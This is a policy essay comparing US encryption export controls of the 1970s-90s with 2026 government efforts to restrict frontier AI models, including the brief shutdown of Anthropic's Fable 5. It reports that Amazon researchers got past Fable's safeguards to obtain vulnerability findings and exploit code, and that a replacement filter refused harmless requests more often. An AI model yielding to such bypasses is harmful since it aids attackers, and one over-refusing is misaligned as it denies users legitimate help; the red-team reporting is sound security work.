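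The NSA's official efforts did not go much better. In 1978 it had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then backed down after protests. That same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using export rules to stop researchers from publishing would violate the First Amendment. The NSA also wanted to fund some of the research, but Adleman objected when it offered to take over part of his civilian grant. The government was already funding some of this work through the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which both supported the RSA team.

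The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did, and the NSA rarely objected. The arrangement had little force because researchers faced no penalty for ignoring it.

### Encryption as a munition

The government had more power over products. The State Department listed strong encryption as a munition, along with howitzers and missiles, so an American company needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 software companies could get permission fairly easily if they limited keys to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys of 128 bits, the length used in the American version of Netscape's web browser.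 In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit export version in eight days, using about 120 computers. The rules weakened security for Americans too, since some companies sold the same weak product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption without ending wiretaps. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing a serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. The receiving chip would not work if the checksum was wrong.

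In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, which was making the first Clipper phones, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on prototype hardware. The other chip accepted the fake field, but the police could not use it, and the user kept the strong encryption. The wait was awkward for a phone call but much less of a problem for email.

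Clipper was voluntary, and the government hoped to make it standard by buying the phones itself and letting companies export them easily. But foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, though weak demand would probably have ended the programme anyway.

### Zimmermann and Bernstein

Individuals were harder to control than telephone companies. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of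 a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him he would need a licence, so he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech. She also found that a licensing system for it was unconstitutional if it set officials no firm deadlines and gave applicants no prompt court review of a refusal. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein v. United States* is famous for establishing that code is speech, but it left no binding appeals court precedent.

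### Why the controls ended

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time government review. People who published free source code only had to notify the government. Some controls remained, especially for countries under sanctions.

Accounts of this change differ in emphasis. Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) is mainly about the researchers and activists who defied the NSA. In their histories, Diffie and the security policy specialist Susan Landau give more weight to the computer industry, its allies in Congress and the spread of free software. The industry's case was strong by 1999. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries that year, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone who wanted it. Online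 shopping also needed secure payments. More than half of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support.

Commerce and foreign competition therefore look like the main reasons the controls ended. The court case added pressure, since the government risked a binding defeat, and free copying made the rules hard to defend. But copying alone did not end the controls, which lasted until 2000 even though PGP was available around the world by the early 1990s. In the meantime, they achieved much of what the NSA wanted, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for years much of it was weak. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use export-strength keys left over from the controls.

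### Bargaining between the state, firms and researchers

Jade Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), uses cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology to model how the politics of a strategic technology develops. In her model, the state, firms and researchers each have their own goals, resources and constraints, and they cooperate or come into conflict depending on how these fit together. In the encryption dispute, researchers wanted to publish and companies wanted to export, so both opposed the government. During the Second World War, all three wanted much the same thing.

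Leung used this model to predict that AI firms would face more legal constraints and more pressure to serve national defence, though some would sell to the state willingly. She expected researchers to lose influence despite the employee protests of the time, and the state to control AI with tools such as export controls. This was a good forecast. Google's staff had pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018, so the obvious prediction in 2019 was that engineers would gain power. The model is less informative about timing, and its predictions are broad enough to fit several quite different histories.

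### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, largely because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order sets out a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. In the order, Trump disclaimed any authority for a mandatory licensing or approval system.

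The 30-day period was a compromise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had wanted 14. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the result.

A short head start has a reasonable purpose, because if a model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals, the people responsible for it can use the time to fix them. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. Inman's panel had no comparable use for the delay it asked cryptographers to accept, because their papers usually described protections rather than attacks.

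### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

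Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the action to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

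Anthropic wanted to show that the restriction was unnecessary. But its test used competitors' models as well as its own, so others could repeat it. If the result is right, blocking Fable denied attackers very little in this case. Officials had only days to judge, and they may still have worried that a method that got past the safeguards once would later reveal something worse.

On 26 June the government let a small group of cybersecurity organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.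 Some of this extended work the two sides were already doing, so not all of it resulted from the export controls.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a confidential notice that imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But Fable users type questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. It also could not rely on a specific control on model weights, because in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that contained one.

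The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, but it requires a huge number of questions, so it is a better reason to block suspicious bulk use than to block every foreigner, including those who want help with an email. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted them.

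### Voluntary testing or licensing

OpenAI changed its plans while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

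Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, which left outsiders unsure which models it covers, who may see it, and whether a developer can also share a model with foreign governments. In a longer piece for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. He objects that a president can now decide in secret which company may release a model and who gets it first. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as creating an involuntary approval system.

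"Licensing" is a slightly too strong word for this, because OpenAI would have broken no published rule by refusing the government's request, and two cases in one month are little evidence of a system. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could shut down a model with one letter, and no company would ignore that. Emil Michael later made the threat explicit in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, vowing to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government.

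Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to defend. Licensing laws normally specify what standard a company has to meet and where it can appeal. Judge Patel objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked similar protections. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the lack of a published threshold for when a lab has failed to cooperate, and warns that a future administration could punish a company for political opinions in its model's output.

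The First Amendment argument may be weaker for Fable than it was for Bernstein. He wanted to publish his code for others to read, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free speech protections. That seems sensible, since a deadline and a right of appeal would barely hinder the government if it had good reasons for a restriction.

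At the end of September the labs also signed an agreement outside the framework, which Trump called morally binding. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to check the work. After further talks with government officials, the companies were aiming to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

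### Why AI is easier to restrict than encryption

The government could cut off access to Fable within hours, but in the 1990s it could not stop people from using PGP. The main reason is that PGP users had their own copies, while Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Closed model, such as Fable 5 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | High, since users never receive the weights | Almost nothing after release |
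| Suppliers | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A few leading American labs | Several, in the United States, China and elsewhere |
| Need for scarce chips | None | Large, for training and for serving many users | Large for training, smaller for running one copy |
| Where controls can work | Mainly on companies' products | At the lab or its cloud suppliers | Before release, or on chips |

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. As with PGP, the developer can't take back the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because training a leading model takes a great many advanced processors, whereas writing PGP required no rare hardware. Restricting chips may slow foreign developers, but it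 does nothing about models they have already released.

Foreign open-weight models may eventually undermine AI controls, as foreign encryption products undermined the munitions rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. The American labs still have a clear lead, so the government can delay public access to the most advanced abilities for a while. The delay is most useful if defenders take advantage of it. A permanent ban on foreign customers would be much harder to justify, because they would probably turn to a Chinese model that American officials could not shut off.

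Having few suppliers helps the government in the short run, but it also makes each decision matter more. When the State Department refused an encryption licence, the customer could often buy something similar in another country, whereas the Commerce Department's block on Fable took away a product that businesses around the world had already started to rely on.

### What the government could compel

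The government can use export controls to stop a company from supplying a model, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order a company to supply one or to serve the government first. A company that wilfully disobeys such an order can be fined up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but its managers also risk prosecution and up to a year in prison.

The act is most useful for getting more of something that a company already makes. If the Pentagon needed extra computing capacity for Claude during a war, an order to serve it before other customers would fit the law fairly well. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth instead threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits. The act might let the government remove a line from a contract, but making engineers retrain a model to do things it refuses to do would be closer to ordering a new product. Dario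 Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential to national security. Hegseth eventually chose the supply chain risk designation, so no court ruled on how far the act goes.

The government can also use the act to demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Reporting rules are a less drastic use of the act because they leave a company free to design and sell its product. If Biden's order had stayed in force, it would have given officials some of the information they now seek through a voluntary framework.

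A president who wanted to take over a lab today would probably need a new law. The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. The president also can't rely on wartime need alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do this without Congress.

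### Proposals for a government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start its own project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily rather than be seized. He thought their relationship with the government might resemble Lockheed's or Boeing's with the Pentagon. Congress would help pay for enormous computing clusters, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

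Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a model's weights could be stolen. A spy who copies them gets the result of billions of dollars of work, and Aschenbrenner doubts that start-ups can protect themselves against China's intelligence services. He also thinks that a technology with such military power belongs under an elected government's chain of command, and that a secure lead would let the United States slow down at dangerous moments to make its systems safer.

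A serious weakness of the comparison with the atomic bomb is that bombs had no civilian market, so the government took little from private companies by keeping the work to itself. Frontier labs already sell to a huge number of civilian customers, whose payments help finance the next model. A secret project would have to either keep that business running or replace its revenue with public money.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also object that China would notice an American crash programme and might sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. A project that needs giant data centres would be hard to hide. But China might feel just as threatened by private companies making the same progress, so the objection applies to racing for superintelligence in general as well as to a government project.

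The more specific problem is that a single government project would concentrate power. Today, a president who wants to misuse a model has to deal with several companies, some of which may refuse. With a single project, the main checks would be Congress, the courts and the project's own staff, all of whom would find secret work hard to oversee. Aschenbrenner can fairly answer that the head of a private company faces fewer formal checks than a president. His case would be stronger if Congress had already set rules for who could use such a system and who could inspect it.

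A smaller step would be to keep the labs private and impose strict security standards on the most capable models, with government help against foreign spies. This would deal with much of the danger of theft without putting every advanced model under one authority. It would not satisfy people who think private companies should never own superintelligence. So far the government has preferred to supervise the labs and buy from them, and has not tried to run one.
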